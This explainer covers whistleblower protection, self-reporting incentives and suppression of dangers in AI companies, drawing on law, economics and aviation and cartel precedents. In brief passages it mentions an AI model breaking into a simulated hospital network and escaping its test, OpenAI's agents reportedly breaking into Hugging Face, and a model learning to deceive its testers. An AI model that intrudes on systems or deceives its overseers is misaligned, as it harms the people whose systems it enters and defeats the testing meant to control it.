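# Whistleblower protection, responsible disclosure and suppression in AI development

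## Who reports AI dangers, and to whom

Whistleblower protection is the set of laws and contract terms that stop employers from punishing people who report dangers or wrongdoing they learn of at work. It matters in AI development because the people who train and test an advanced model usually find out what is wrong with it before anyone outside the company does. Two related subjects are responsible disclosure, which means passing on knowledge of a danger so that someone can deal with it and nobody can exploit it, and the concealment of dangers by companies that know about them. Companies also have to decide whether to report on themselves, and they face much the same pressures as an employee, because reporting has immediate drawbacks for the reporter while most of the benefit goes to other people.

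A *whistleblower* is a person who learns of a danger or wrongdoing through work and reports it to someone able to act on it. For example, an engineer is a whistleblower if she sees an unreleased model break into a simulated hospital network during a test and tells her company's board that the launch should be delayed. Her report is a *protected disclosure* if the law forbids her employer from punishing her for making it, as a statute might if she sent the same test results to a regulator. *Retaliation* is any harm that someone suffers because of a report, such as dismissal, demotion, or loss of pay or shares. The company would be retaliating if it cancelled the engineer's shares because she had gone to the board. A *self-report* is a company's own report to an authority about an incident or breach for which it may be responsible, such as a notice that the model had escaped its test and reached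 a real hospital. *Suppression* is deliberately keeping information about a danger from people entitled to receive it, as a manager would by deleting the test log before an inspector arrived.

The engineer might also be mistaken, perhaps because the simulated network had a flaw that no real hospital's network has. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), which sets minimum whistleblower protections for the member states, allows for such mistakes. According to the European criminal-law journal eucrim, reporters qualify if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true when they reported it, which lawyers call a reasonable-belief standard. However, the Directive covers only reports of breaches of Union law, a restriction that matters a good deal for AI.

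### Reporters and destinations

Three groups can report a danger from an AI system: employees and contractors, the company itself, and outside evaluators. Outside evaluators are independent organisations or researchers who test a company's models or investigate its incidents.

Employees and contractors see the work as it happens. The European Commission's *Whistleblower (Directive 2019/1937)* describes such people as "often the first to know" about threats to the public interest. They also stand to lose a salary, shares and a career. The company holds more records than any one employee can see, but a self-report can bring fines, lawsuits and bad press, so it has a reason to wait. When AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed its part only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, according to Koch (2026),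 in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece with two co-authors. (That order of events is compatible with concealment, and also with a company that had not yet worked out what its agents had done.)

Outside evaluators have no job at the company to lose, but their work still depends partly on protecting insiders. They see what the company shows them and learn much of the rest from its staff. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), a paper on outside checks of companies' safety promises, warns that employees may withhold information from reviewers because they fear breaching a confidentiality agreement. Its remedies include credibly anonymous interviews, whistleblower protections and a clear explanation from management of what staff may say.

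A person can report a danger to someone inside the company, to an authority such as a regulator, or to the public. Reporting internally keeps the company's secrets inside it, and a manager or board can halt a launch the same day, but the people who receive the report may have caused the problem. An outside authority is more removed from the company and may have the power to demand documents, but there may be no authority responsible for the danger in question. Public disclosure can put pressure on everyone involved, but it can't be undone.

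EU law recognises all three destinations. It encourages people to report internally first if the company can deal with the breach effectively and they see no risk of retaliation, but it also protects those who go straight to an authority.

People often report the same danger to more than one body. In 2024 a Microsoft software engineer told the company's board and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, that the image generator Copilot Designer was producing violent pictures alongside images of children. *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025) describes the case and adds that Microsoft allegedly kept marketing the product without significant changes.

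In older cases from other fields, whistleblowers often turned to outside recipients as they made further reports. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. Half of the whistleblowers took their first report outside the organisation, and over 80% had reported outside by their last report. At least 90% were employees of the organisation they reported, and between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation (the range reflects cases with missing information). The sample probably overstates both outside reporting and retaliation, because the cases are famous ones and problems that managers quietly fixed after the first complaint were unlikely to make the lists. The shift towards outside reporting is better supported, since Beri and Baker note that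 earlier research without this bias also found it.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

The first widely known statement of the problem in AI was *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter published by thirteen people on 4 June 2024. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, Ramana Kumar had left DeepMind, and Neel Nanda still worked at DeepMind after an earlier period at Anthropic, another leading developer. Six stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the field's most prominent researchers, endorsed the letter. It appeared shortly after OpenAI had backed away from exit agreements that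 departing employees had to sign or risk losing their shares.

Its case for relying on insiders starts from the substantial non-public information that AI companies hold about what their systems can do, how well their protective measures work and how serious the various risks are. When the signers wrote, the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this with governments and none to share it with anyone else. An outsider can put questions to a model after its release, but cannot watch a training run (the long computation that produces the model), read the internal tests that went badly, or examine an unreleased model.

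Even a company's public promises are hard to check from outside. Hilton gave an example in a statement that the newsletter writer thezvi reprinted in *OpenAI #8*. He thought OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company will test for dangerous capabilities, was thorough and well drafted. But if the testing team had too little time to do the tests properly, only people inside would know, and they would have nobody to tell except the company.

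California's SB 53 now requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report certain serious incidents to the state. In September 2026, several companies also agreed, in a voluntary White House accord, to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Under both arrangements, outsiders still rely largely on what the company records and hands over, and an employee is often the only person in a position to notice that something is missing.

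The letter's second argument was that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while no regulation yet covered many of the risks that worried the signers. Unlike an accountant who finds false books, a researcher who finds that a model has learned to deceive its testers may be unable to point to a statute that her employer has broken.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, imagine an OpenAI employee who, before the July 2026 break-in, foresaw that the model could escape its test environment and warned a government body. They argue that it is unclear whether American law would have protected that employee. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger", but only from government employees. Laws covering private companies mostly apply to particular kinds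 of wrongdoing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also observes that protection is stronger in the public sector, while private companies build most of the models.

Lawyers disagree about how wide the gap is. TechTarget's *Catastrophic AI risks highlight need for whistleblower laws* reported the views of several in the week of the letter. Stephen Kohn, who represents whistleblowers, pointed out that about 45 states, including California, recognise a public-policy exception, which can protect a worker who raises a valid concern about a catastrophic danger without proving that anyone broke the law. Geoffrey Rapp, a law professor at the University of Toledo, saw little federal protection unless the employee could fit the report under an existing statute. For instance, if a company lied to investors about the risks of its AI, securities law might protect an employee who exposed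 the lie, even though a warning about the risk itself had no protection. The signers' claim is therefore too sweeping if it means that no law could protect someone who gives such a warning, but it is accurate as a description of what an employee can count on before speaking. SB 53 has since narrowed the gap in California for catastrophic risks, and a broader federal bill was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

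With the law in that state, the signers turned to the companies and asked them to commit to four things:

1. to neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risk, and not to punish such criticism by withholding money or shares that a person has already earned;
2. to set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation;
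3. to support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may raise concerns with the same bodies and with the public, so long as they protect trade secrets;
4. not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI answered on the same day, saying that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that the company also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and to a Safety and Security Committee led by board members and the company's safety leaders. These measures partly meet the second request, but a company hotline does not give employees an independent body to turn to, and the statement contained no promise about retaliation. A Google spokesman declined to comment to *The New York Times*, and DeepMind did not respond to TIME.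 No current Anthropic employee was among the signers. Amanda Askell, a researcher at Anthropic, said in the public discussion that the company had an anonymous hotline for concerns about whether it was following its own safety policy.

Some critics thought the signers were too cautious. A commentary on the site of CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, criticized the letter for focusing on legal protection when the signers could simply speak out and accept the consequences. That criticism may be fair to people with savings and good prospects, but it is a poor basis for a reporting system, which also has to work for employees of ordinary courage.

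### What unlimited disclosure would cost

The fourth request drew the most serious objection, from Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI and whose reply thezvi also reprinted. Achiam agreed that whistleblower protections have to exist in some form, but he read the letter as asking for a policy that let safety staff disclose whatever they judged right. He warned that confidential information from a leading AI company can be "outright dangerous" in the wrong hands, whatever the motives of the person who releases it. He also predicted that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if they expected to read about those meetings later, and that the researchers would know less about the dangers they were there to catch.

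Askell answered the last point from experience. She said colleagues at Anthropic had sought her out for launch discussions, knowing she might delay the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. But her example concerns objections raised in internal discussions, whereas Achiam worried about confidential material getting out.

Achiam overstated what the letter asks for. Its signers accept that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists. They don't specify who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. In practice, the employee with the grievance would decide. Taking a middle position, thezvi supported the first three requests but thought that the fourth went too far as written, and that a regulator able to receive secrets in confidence would be a better solution.

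Disclosure without limits can do damage. A report that a model can break into hospital networks is most convincing when it includes the method, but a criminal would want the method too. Competitors may learn a great deal from a leaked account of how a company trains its models, even if the public learns little about danger from it. False accusations can also hurt people, and the Council of the European Union, in a paper on the draft Directive, gave preventing "unjustified reputational damage" as one reason to encourage internal reporting first.

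Too little protection does harm that is harder to see, because an employee who foresees an accident keeps quiet. The company launches on schedule, and nobody outside it learns that someone could have prevented the accident.

Companies and their staff can disagree about which of these dangers the same conduct involves. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying that they had mishandled sensitive information. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* relayed press accounts that the company had accused them of passing it to an outside safety organisation. Koch reports that the researchers replied that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. The public has not seen the information, so it cannot judge whether OpenAI was guarding a legitimate secret or punishing people for talking to evaluators.

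## Why punishing every report leads to silence

A company that discovers an incident before anyone outside does can report it or keep quiet, and either choice may cost it money. If it reports, it pays whatever penalty the authority imposes on companies that come forward, which we can call R. If it keeps quiet it may pay nothing, but there is some chance, q, that the authority finds out anyway and imposes a larger penalty, F. A company that thinks only about money compares R with the average cost of silence, and reports only if

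R ≤ qF

Suppose that F is $1 million and that the authority discovers one hidden incident in five, so q is 0.2. Silence then costs the company $200,000 on average, and it reports only if R, the penalty for reporting, is $200,000 or less. If the authority charges the full $1 million whether or not the company confesses, reporting costs five times as much as silence. Charging the same penalty in both cases produces reports only when detection is certain, and then the authority doesn't need them.

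Employees can raise q, the chance that a concealed incident is discovered, without any more inspections. Raising q from 0.2 to 0.5 requires a 37.5% chance that someone inside reveals an incident the inspectors would have missed. If ten employees know about the incident and decide independently, each needs slightly less than a 5% chance of speaking up. The company's threshold then rises to $500,000, so it now reports when the reporting penalty is $400,000, where before it would have kept quiet.

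Insider protection and leniency therefore reinforce each other. Leniency makes reporting less damaging and protected insiders make silence riskier, so an authority that has both can set a higher R without deterring reports.

### Leniency and deterrence

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that leniency for violators who confess need not make violations cheaper. In its model, people commit a harmful act if they gain more from it than they expect to pay in penalties. Without self-reporting, they expect to pay qF, or $200,000 in the example. If the authority accepts exactly $200,000 from anyone who confesses, violators still expect to pay $200,000, so the same people commit the act. A company that could save $150,000 by skipping a safety test has no reason to skip it under either scheme.

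The authority gains from self-reporting because it has fewer companies to inspect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies commit violations, and the authority inspects a fifth of all companies, or 200. Once the 100 violators confess, it needs to inspect only a fifth of the other 900, or 180, to keep the chance of inspection the same. Violators who dislike risk also gain, since they pay a known sum instead of risking a much larger one.

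Deterrence weakens if R falls below qF. If R is $100,000, the company that saves $150,000 by skipping the test can confess, pay R and keep $50,000. Setting R too low also weakens the incentive to prevent accidents, because a company bases its spending on precautions partly on what it will pay when they fail.

In *Profitable Misconduct* (2025), Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer raise this objection for cases where deterrence is already weak and harmful misconduct is profitable. They show that lower penalties for companies that report themselves or set up compliance programmes can increase total harm by making misconduct more profitable. *The Perverse Effect of Corporate Leniency Programs* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's blog, describes a prosecutors' programme under which a company that reports itself and cooperates faces no prosecution, financial penalty or outside monitor, even if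 the authorities have already detected the misconduct and the media have reported it.

Those terms weaken deterrence and also remove any reason to report early, since a company can get the same treatment after it is exposed. Kaplow and Shavell's analysis implies that the discount should shrink as the evidence builds up. The discount needed to bring a violator forward is (1 − q)F, which is $800,000 when q is 0.2 but only $100,000 when q is 0.9. By this reasoning, OpenAI's disclosure deserves a smaller discount than one made before Hugging Face announced the July 2026 break-in, provided that OpenAI knew enough to disclose earlier.

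A company might also confess to less than it did. If the reporting penalty is $200,000 for a serious incident and $50,000 for a minor one, a company could save $150,000 by describing a serious incident as minor. If an inspection exposed the lie, it would pay another $950,000, bringing its total to the $1 million maximum. The authority has to inspect about 16% of minor reports to make lying cost more than it saves on average. It also has to inspect 20% of the companies that report nothing, but it needn't inspect those that admit to the most serious kind of incident. In Kaplow and Shavell's best scheme, the penalty for a false report is as high as possible, and a company that tells the truth pays nothing beyond the reporting penalty, R.

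### Companies that stop looking

Kaplow and Shavell mostly assume that violators know what they have done. A large company often has to investigate to find out, and its findings can become evidence against it. Arlen (1994) argued in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* that if the law uses what a company learns to punish it, the company may choose to learn less.

Suppose a company expects ten incidents a year, of which the authority would discover two. If the penalty is $1 million for each discovered incident, the company expects to pay $2 million a year. A better monitoring programme would prevent two of the ten incidents, but it would also produce test results and emails that raise the authority's chance of discovering each of the other eight from 0.2 to 0.4. The company would then expect to pay $3.2 million, 60% more than before, even though its product would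 be safer.

A discount for self-reporting can reverse this. If R is $200,000, the company can report all eight incidents for $1.6 million, which is $400,000 less than it would have paid without monitoring. Monitoring then saves the company money as long as the programme costs less than $400,000. AI companies often face this choice when they decide how hard to test a model for dangerous abilities, how long to keep its logs, and whether to write up a worrying result.

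The law can also require companies to look for their own misconduct. *Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2012) uses the term "corporate policing" for effective compliance programmes, self-reporting and full cooperation with investigators, all of which make it more likely that the guilty individuals face punishment. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), writing in the *New York University Law Review*, favoured a high penalty, reduced for companies that police themselves in these ways. A company that fulfilled all its policing duties would still owe the harm divided by the chance of detection. If each incident did $100,000 of harm and the authority detected one in five, the company would owe $500,000 for each detected incident, so that on average it paid for the harm it did. A company that had neglected its duties would owe more.

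American practice has some of these features. Arlen and Kahan write in *Corporate Governance Regulation Through Non-Prosecution* that companies generally avoid a formal conviction and pay less if they maintain an effective compliance programme, report the wrongdoing they detect and cooperate with federal authorities. But Arlen and Kraakman concluded that the federal sentencing guidelines of their time gave companies too little reason to monitor, investigate and report. They thought the same of state laws that kept companies' environmental audits out of evidence.

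A compliance programme is also easier to set up than to use. *Deterring Corporate Crime* (2022) argues that countries should not exempt a company from liability merely because it has adopted a programme that appears effective. Under that approach, an AI company would get no credit for a published testing policy unless it had run the tests and acted on the results.

### The employee's choice

An employee makes a similar calculation, but most of the benefit of her report goes to strangers. For example, an engineer might think her report has a 10% chance of preventing an accident that would cost the public $50 million, so on average the report is worth $5 million to the public. (All the figures in this example are invented.) If her employer retaliates, she loses $1.5 million: $200,000 in pay while she looks for work, $800,000 in shares, and $500,000 in later earnings because other companies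 hesitate to hire her. With a 40% chance of retaliation, her expected loss is $600,000. The 40% is lower than the rate Beri and Baker found among famous whistleblowers, whose cases probably overstate the risk.

The public would gain more than eight times what she expects to lose, but she doesn't receive the $5 million, so her decision depends on how much she is willing to sacrifice. Suppose she would give up $2 million of her own money to be certain of preventing the accident, which is more than most people would. A 10% chance of preventing it is then worth $200,000 to her, which is less than she expects to lose, so she keeps quiet.

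If a law cuts the chance of retaliation to 20% and courts restore two-thirds of whatever she loses, her expected loss falls to $100,000 and she reports. However, she thinks there is a 30% chance that she has misread the danger. If the law protects only reports that turn out to be correct, her expected loss is $100,000 if she is right and the original $600,000 if she is wrong. That averages $250,000, so she keeps quiet again. A reasonable-belief standard, which covers honest mistakes, brings her expected loss back to $100,000.

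Paying the engineer can also change the outcome. *Money Laundering and Whistleblowers* (Spagnolo and Nyreröd, 2021) assesses financial rewards for people who give authorities particularly valuable information about severe failures to stop money laundering. Without any legal protection, the engineer would need an expected reward of at least $400,000, such as a one-in-five chance of $2 million. American reward programmes typically pay a share of the money the authority recovers, so they offer little to someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

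Some employees have taken part in the wrongdoing. Angelucci and Han model this case and find that full amnesty for employees who confess is the best policy if employees care only about their average outcome. When an employer reports its employees, the authority should also partly reduce the employer's penalty but punish those employees in full. An employee who has broken the law then has a reason to confess before her company names her. In an AI company, though, this arrangement could tempt managers to blame a junior engineer for their own decisions, so an authority would need to check who gave the orders.

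### Authorities that act on every report

If an authority acts whenever an employee reports something serious, employees may stop reporting. Chassang and Padró i Miquel explain why in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, using a model with an authority, a person who may misbehave, and a potential whistleblower who can see the misbehaviour. The person who misbehaves can threaten to retaliate if the authority intervenes. The more strongly interventions depend on reports, the more he can infer from an intervention about who reported, and the better he can aim his threats.

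In a simple example, only one researcher knows about a failed safety test. Her manager thinks there is a 20% chance that she will report it, and he threatens to end her career if inspectors arrive. If inspectors visit only after a report, their arrival proves that she talked. If they also visit 10% of companies at random, he can be only about 71% sure that she did. If they raise that to 50%, he can be only about 33% sure, and punishing her would usually mean ruining a useful researcher who said nothing. He therefore has less reason to carry out the threat, so it is less believable.

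For AI, random inspections are a better way to create this doubt than leaving some reports without a visible response. They cost more, but they let the authority respond to every urgent warning. Withholding a visible response would be hard to defend if the report concerned a model that might soon do serious harm. When the danger allows some delay, inspectors can also wait until the next routine visit to follow up on a report. The problem is worst in small teams, and very few people may see an unreleased model's most alarming results.

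Severe punishment of the accused can also make reports less reliable. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a person who could abuse several victims. If a conviction would hurt him far more than the abuse benefits him, he has reason not to abuse several people at once. A victim therefore suspects that the others have nothing to report, and hesitates to accuse him alone. Reports in this model can end up carrying almost no information, and one remedy is a lighter punishment. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) reaches a similar result when witnesses risk retaliation and a severe punishment depends on the combined accusations. The argument applies better to harassment or bullying inside an AI company than to most technical dangers. If ten engineers have read the same log, each knows that the others have seen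 the same evidence, so each can expect support.

### Penalties that produce too many reports

Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, showed how raising the penalty for failing to report can backfire when the reporter is unsure what it has seen. In his model, banks have to tell the government about transactions that may be money laundering. A bank pays a fine if it fails to report a transaction that the government later prosecutes, but nothing if it reports an innocent one. The government sees only whether the bank has filed a report, because a short form can't convey everything the bank knows.

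The same arithmetic applies to an AI company whose monitoring software flags 1,000 odd events, of which 100 are real dangers. If the company's engineers examine each event and judge nine out of ten correctly, they will classify 180 as dangerous, and half of those will be real dangers. Of the 820 they clear, only 10 will be. If the company reports the 180, a regulator knows where to look. If it reports all 1,000, one report in ten describes a real danger, which is the same rate the regulator would have known without any reports.

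The size of the fine determines which of these happens. Suppose each report costs the company $1,000 to prepare, a proper examination of each event costs $500, and the regulator uncovers 5% of the real dangers that nobody reports. In Takáts's model, a fine below about $150,000 is too small to make the company examine the events. Above about $1.64 million, the company does best to report even the events that its own engineers have cleared. Only a fine between these figures makes it examine every event and report just those that look dangerous.

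Takáts concludes that the fine for failing to report money laundering should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government will already be investigating more transactions, so a bank that doesn't report is more likely to be fined, and raising the fine as well would push the bank to report everything. He also proposes charging banks a fee for each report, which would make them more selective, and creating a safe harbour that temporarily exempts banks with good reporting records from fines.

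His evidence comes from the United States, where fines rose steeply from the mid-1990s. The yearly number of reports from banks and other deposit-taking institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount of laundering stayed roughly flat. The agency that receives the reports complained of "defensive filing" by banks that reported transactions whether or not they were suspicious. The figures fit the theory but don't prove it, since prosecutors may also have changed their priorities after the attacks of September 2001.

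Later research is mixed. Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) still treat crying wolf as a crucial flaw that any anti-money laundering system has to fix. But Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared Italian banks before and after inspections and found that inspected banks filed more reports, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. A plausible reason is that an inspector can check whether a bank examined its transactions properly, whereas a fine for a missed case depends on how the case turned out.

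Takáts assumes that nobody can later reconstruct what a bank knew when it decided not to report. With an AI company, a regulator often can, if someone has kept the company's logs and messages. The regulator can then fine the company for hiding a danger that its engineers had recognised and penalise it less for misjudging an ambiguous one, so the company no longer needs to report everything to protect itself.

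### Lawsuits, unknown odds and very large harms

So far R has been the whole cost of reporting. In practice a report can also bring lawsuits, lost customers and bad publicity, which a regulator doesn't control. Suppose these cost the company $500,000 whether it reports an incident or the incident is discovered. Reporting now costs R plus $500,000, while discovery costs $1.5 million.

| Chance of discovery (q) | Highest R that still produces a report, no outside costs | Highest R that still produces a report, $500,000 outside costs |
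|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $200,000 | None: even R = 0 is too high |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| 0.8 | $800,000 | $700,000 |

With q at 0.2, silence costs $300,000 on average and a report costs at least $500,000, so even complete forgiveness by the regulator isn't enough until q reaches one-third. This makes protecting insiders more important, because it can make discovery more likely even if the regulator has no power over lawsuits. Confidentiality can help too. If the regulator keeps the report private and the outside costs fall to $100,000, the company will report at an R of up to $200,000 even when q is 0.2. But people harmed by the incident may then never learn that they have a claim.

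Managers' incentives may also differ from the company's. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's launch may prefer to keep quiet even if reporting would save the company money, especially if she expects to leave before anyone finds out. Admati and colleagues found that pay contracts often undermine penalties aimed at managers as well as those aimed at the company. An authority that looks only at corporate fines can therefore get R and F right and still receive no reports.

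Nobody knows q with much confidence, because an authority can't count the incidents it never discovers. The authority might guess 0.5 and set R at $500,000. The company may know that only three people saw the log and that two of them have since moved abroad. If the company puts q at 0.1, it will report only if R is $100,000 or less. Kaplow and Shavell give this as one reason why people stay silent in practice. They add that some violators underestimate the chance or size of the penalty, that others don't realise they have broken a rule, and that the discount for reporting is often too small. Inspectors can also miss violations they examine. If they miss one in ten, the original threshold of $200,000 drops to $180,000, and inspectors of advanced AI may well miss more.

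An authority that has to guess R should guess low when an early report can limit the damage. Kaplow and Shavell mention a toxic spill, which is easier to contain if someone reports it quickly, and the same is true of an AI agent that has got into other people's computers. Guessing low weakens deterrence somewhat, but the authority gets the warning in time to act on it. The case for a low R is weaker when the misconduct has ended and can do no further harm.

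Fines alone are not enough when the possible harm is very large. Kaplow and Shavell assume that the maximum penalty, which they suggest can be thought of as the violator's wealth, is at least as great as the harm. Without this assumption, self-reporting still saves enforcement costs, but the penalty no longer makes the violator bear the full harm. A company worth $10 billion that risks causing $500 billion of damage can pay for at most 2% of it, even if the authority is certain to catch it. The law may also set a much lower limit. California's SB 53, for example, caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation.

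A regulator therefore has to prevent such accidents with measures that apply beforehand, such as mandatory tests, inspections and the power to stop a launch. These measures depend on early information about near misses and worrying test results. Since fines could never deter a catastrophe adequately, the regulator gives up little by setting R close to zero for a near miss. Kaplow and Shavell also point out that threatening people who fail to report with prison makes self-reporting work better, and costs society nothing as long as everyone who would face prison reports. That threat can still influence an executive whose company could never pay for the damage.

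### Punishing concealment

A penalty for concealment encourages reports, because a company can avoid it by reporting. If a company that hides an incident faces a $1 million penalty on top of F, the average cost of silence doubles from $200,000 to $400,000, and so does the highest R at which the company will report. The same reasoning supports heavy penalties for deleting logs, lying to inspectors and retaliating against employees who speak up.

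Punishment causes silence when a person or company can escape it by saying nothing or by never looking for problems. Such punishments include a full fine for an incident that the company itself reported, liability that grows with every internal test, and dismissal for an honest warning that proves wrong. An authority can still penalize the underlying conduct, and should do so more heavily if the conduct was reckless, as long as the person or company would fare worse by staying silent.

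Penalties for concealment can cause silence when a company has already begun to conceal. Suppose a company hides an incident for three months and then considers reporting it. If the authority charges $1 million for the delay on top of the usual $200,000, confessing costs $1.2 million, while continued silence costs $400,000 on average. The company will keep hiding the incident, and may need to hide more evidence to do so. With these figures, the total penalty for a late confession has to be more than $200,000 to give companies a reason to report promptly, but no more than $400,000 if those that have delayed are to come forward.

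## What happened when other industries protected reports

If people keep quiet because reporting would harm them too much, they should report more once the law reduces that harm. Aviation authorities, cartel prosecutors and fraud investigators have tried to make reporting safer for decades, and hospitals have learned something about how to interpret the results. Nobody can count unreported dangers, so a rise in reports can mean that people have started speaking up or that more things are going wrong.

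### Pilots who report to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. According to AOPA, an association of American aircraft owners and pilots, United Airlines had reported an earlier incident that foreshadowed the crash. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, said it hadn't known what to do with the information.

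The FAA then started its own reporting programme, which ran for about a year and achieved very little. Pilots had reason to distrust it, since the agency collecting their reports could also fine them or suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA handed the job to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. The FAA still pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), but NASA receives the reports.

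Anyone involved in aviation operations can file a report with NASA, including controllers, flight attendants and mechanics. For example, a pilot who has strayed from her assigned altitude fills out a form describing what happened. NASA's analysts read it and may call her with questions. They then send back the part of the form with her name on it and remove other identifying details before the report goes into a public database. If a hazard needs quick attention, NASA sends an alert to someone who can deal with it. By September 2017 NASA had received over 1,485,000 reports and issued more than 6,350 alerts, or about one for every 230 reports.

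The pilot also gets some protection from punishment. The FAA can still find that she broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if she meets the conditions in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*:

1. the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
2. it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence to fly;
3. the FAA has not found her in violation of the rules in the previous five years;
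4. she can prove that she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

The promise of confidentiality also excludes crimes and accidents, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. The FAA originally promised reporters immunity from disciplinary action, but after three years, in 1979, it cut this back to a waiver of the penalty.

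The number of reports kept growing anyway. NASA received an average of about 400 a month in the early days and 7,858 a month in 2017, according to a later edition of the briefing. Protection from penalties can't explain all of them, because about 42% of reports have nothing to do with broken rules, according to AOPA. The reports also led to the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation and tasks during critical parts of a flight.

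The growth in reports is weak evidence for protection because there is no comparison group. Air traffic also increased over those 40 years, and filing became easier. The best comparison is between the FAA's failed programme and NASA's successful one, which began soon afterwards and served the same pilots. It is only one case, but it suggests that who receives the reports matters a great deal.

The database can't show how common a hazard is either. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns that people often mistake the database for a statistically valid sample. NASA has also struggled to keep up with the number of reports. Some years ago the ASRS director told InvestigateWest, a news organisation, that funding had been flat since 1997. Experts looked at every report within three days, but fully processed only 20% of them.

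### Denmark before and after 2001

In 1997, a freedom of information law forced Denmark's aviation authority to reveal the contents of the reports it held. Airlines objected, and the accident investigation board stopped giving the authority supplementary information. The authority received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996, according to a presentation by Denmark's Civil Aviation Administration (2007).

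Parliament responded by unanimously passing a new law, which came into force in August 2001. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* reproduces an account of it by Peter Nørbjerg, who headed incident investigation at Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control. Controllers and pilots must report incidents and can be punished if they don't. In return, the authorities may not punish them for an incident they report within 72 hours, unless it involved an accident, sabotage, or negligence caused by alcohol or drugs. Revealing a reporter's identity is also an offence.

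Naviair received 15 reports in the year before the law, 20 in the first 24 hours under it, and 980 in the first year. Nearly all of the increase must have come from incidents that Danish controllers would previously have kept to themselves, since their error rate surely didn't rise 65-fold in a year. Even the recorded number of "losses of separation", in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50. These are among the most serious incidents a controller can have, and before the law the authorities apparently heard about only a third of them.

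The change was so large and sudden that other causes are unlikely to explain much of it. But the law introduced immunity, strict secrecy and a duty to report together, so the Naviair figures can't show how much each contributed. The figures also come from a single organisation, through an employee who had reason to be proud of the scheme.

Reporting fell by half after the reports were published in 1997, even though publication did not raise the penalty for any mistake. This suggests that people fear exposure as well as punishment. *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (Dekker and Laursen, 2007) describes the same reaction elsewhere, with reporting to confidential systems dropping dramatically or stopping completely when court proceedings or similar events threaten to expose contributors.

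### Cartels and the race to confess

Pilots and controllers mostly report honest mistakes, while members of a cartel, a group of companies that secretly fix prices or divide up customers, report a crime they committed on purpose.

Since 1978, the US Department of Justice had offered leniency to companies that confessed, but its officials decided each case at their discretion, and few companies took the risk. In August 1993 the department made immunity from prosecution automatic, but only for the first company to come forward. The immunity also covered that company's cooperating managers, and a company could now qualify after an investigation had begun.

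Only 17 companies had applied for leniency before the change, about one a year. Afterwards one or two applied every month, according to lecture slides by the economist Joseph Harrington (*Leniency Programs*). Each cartel member now had to worry that another would confess first and leave it to face the full penalty. That worry would have been weaker if the department had offered everyone the same deal.

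A jump in applications doesn't prove that the programme caught more cartels, because applicants might have confessed to cartels that prosecutors were about to uncover anyway or that had already collapsed. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, Miller (2009) tried to measure the programme's effect on cartels themselves. He had no count of secret cartels, so he used all American cartel indictments and similar charges over 20 years.

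If leniency makes cartels easier to detect, discoveries should jump as soon as it begins, because prosecutors start to catch cartels that formed under the old rules. If it also deters companies from forming new cartels, discoveries should later fall below their original level, because fewer cartels are left to find. Miller found both the jump and the later fall. His estimates imply that the rate at which prosecutors detected cartels rose by 62% and the rate at which companies formed them fell by 59%.

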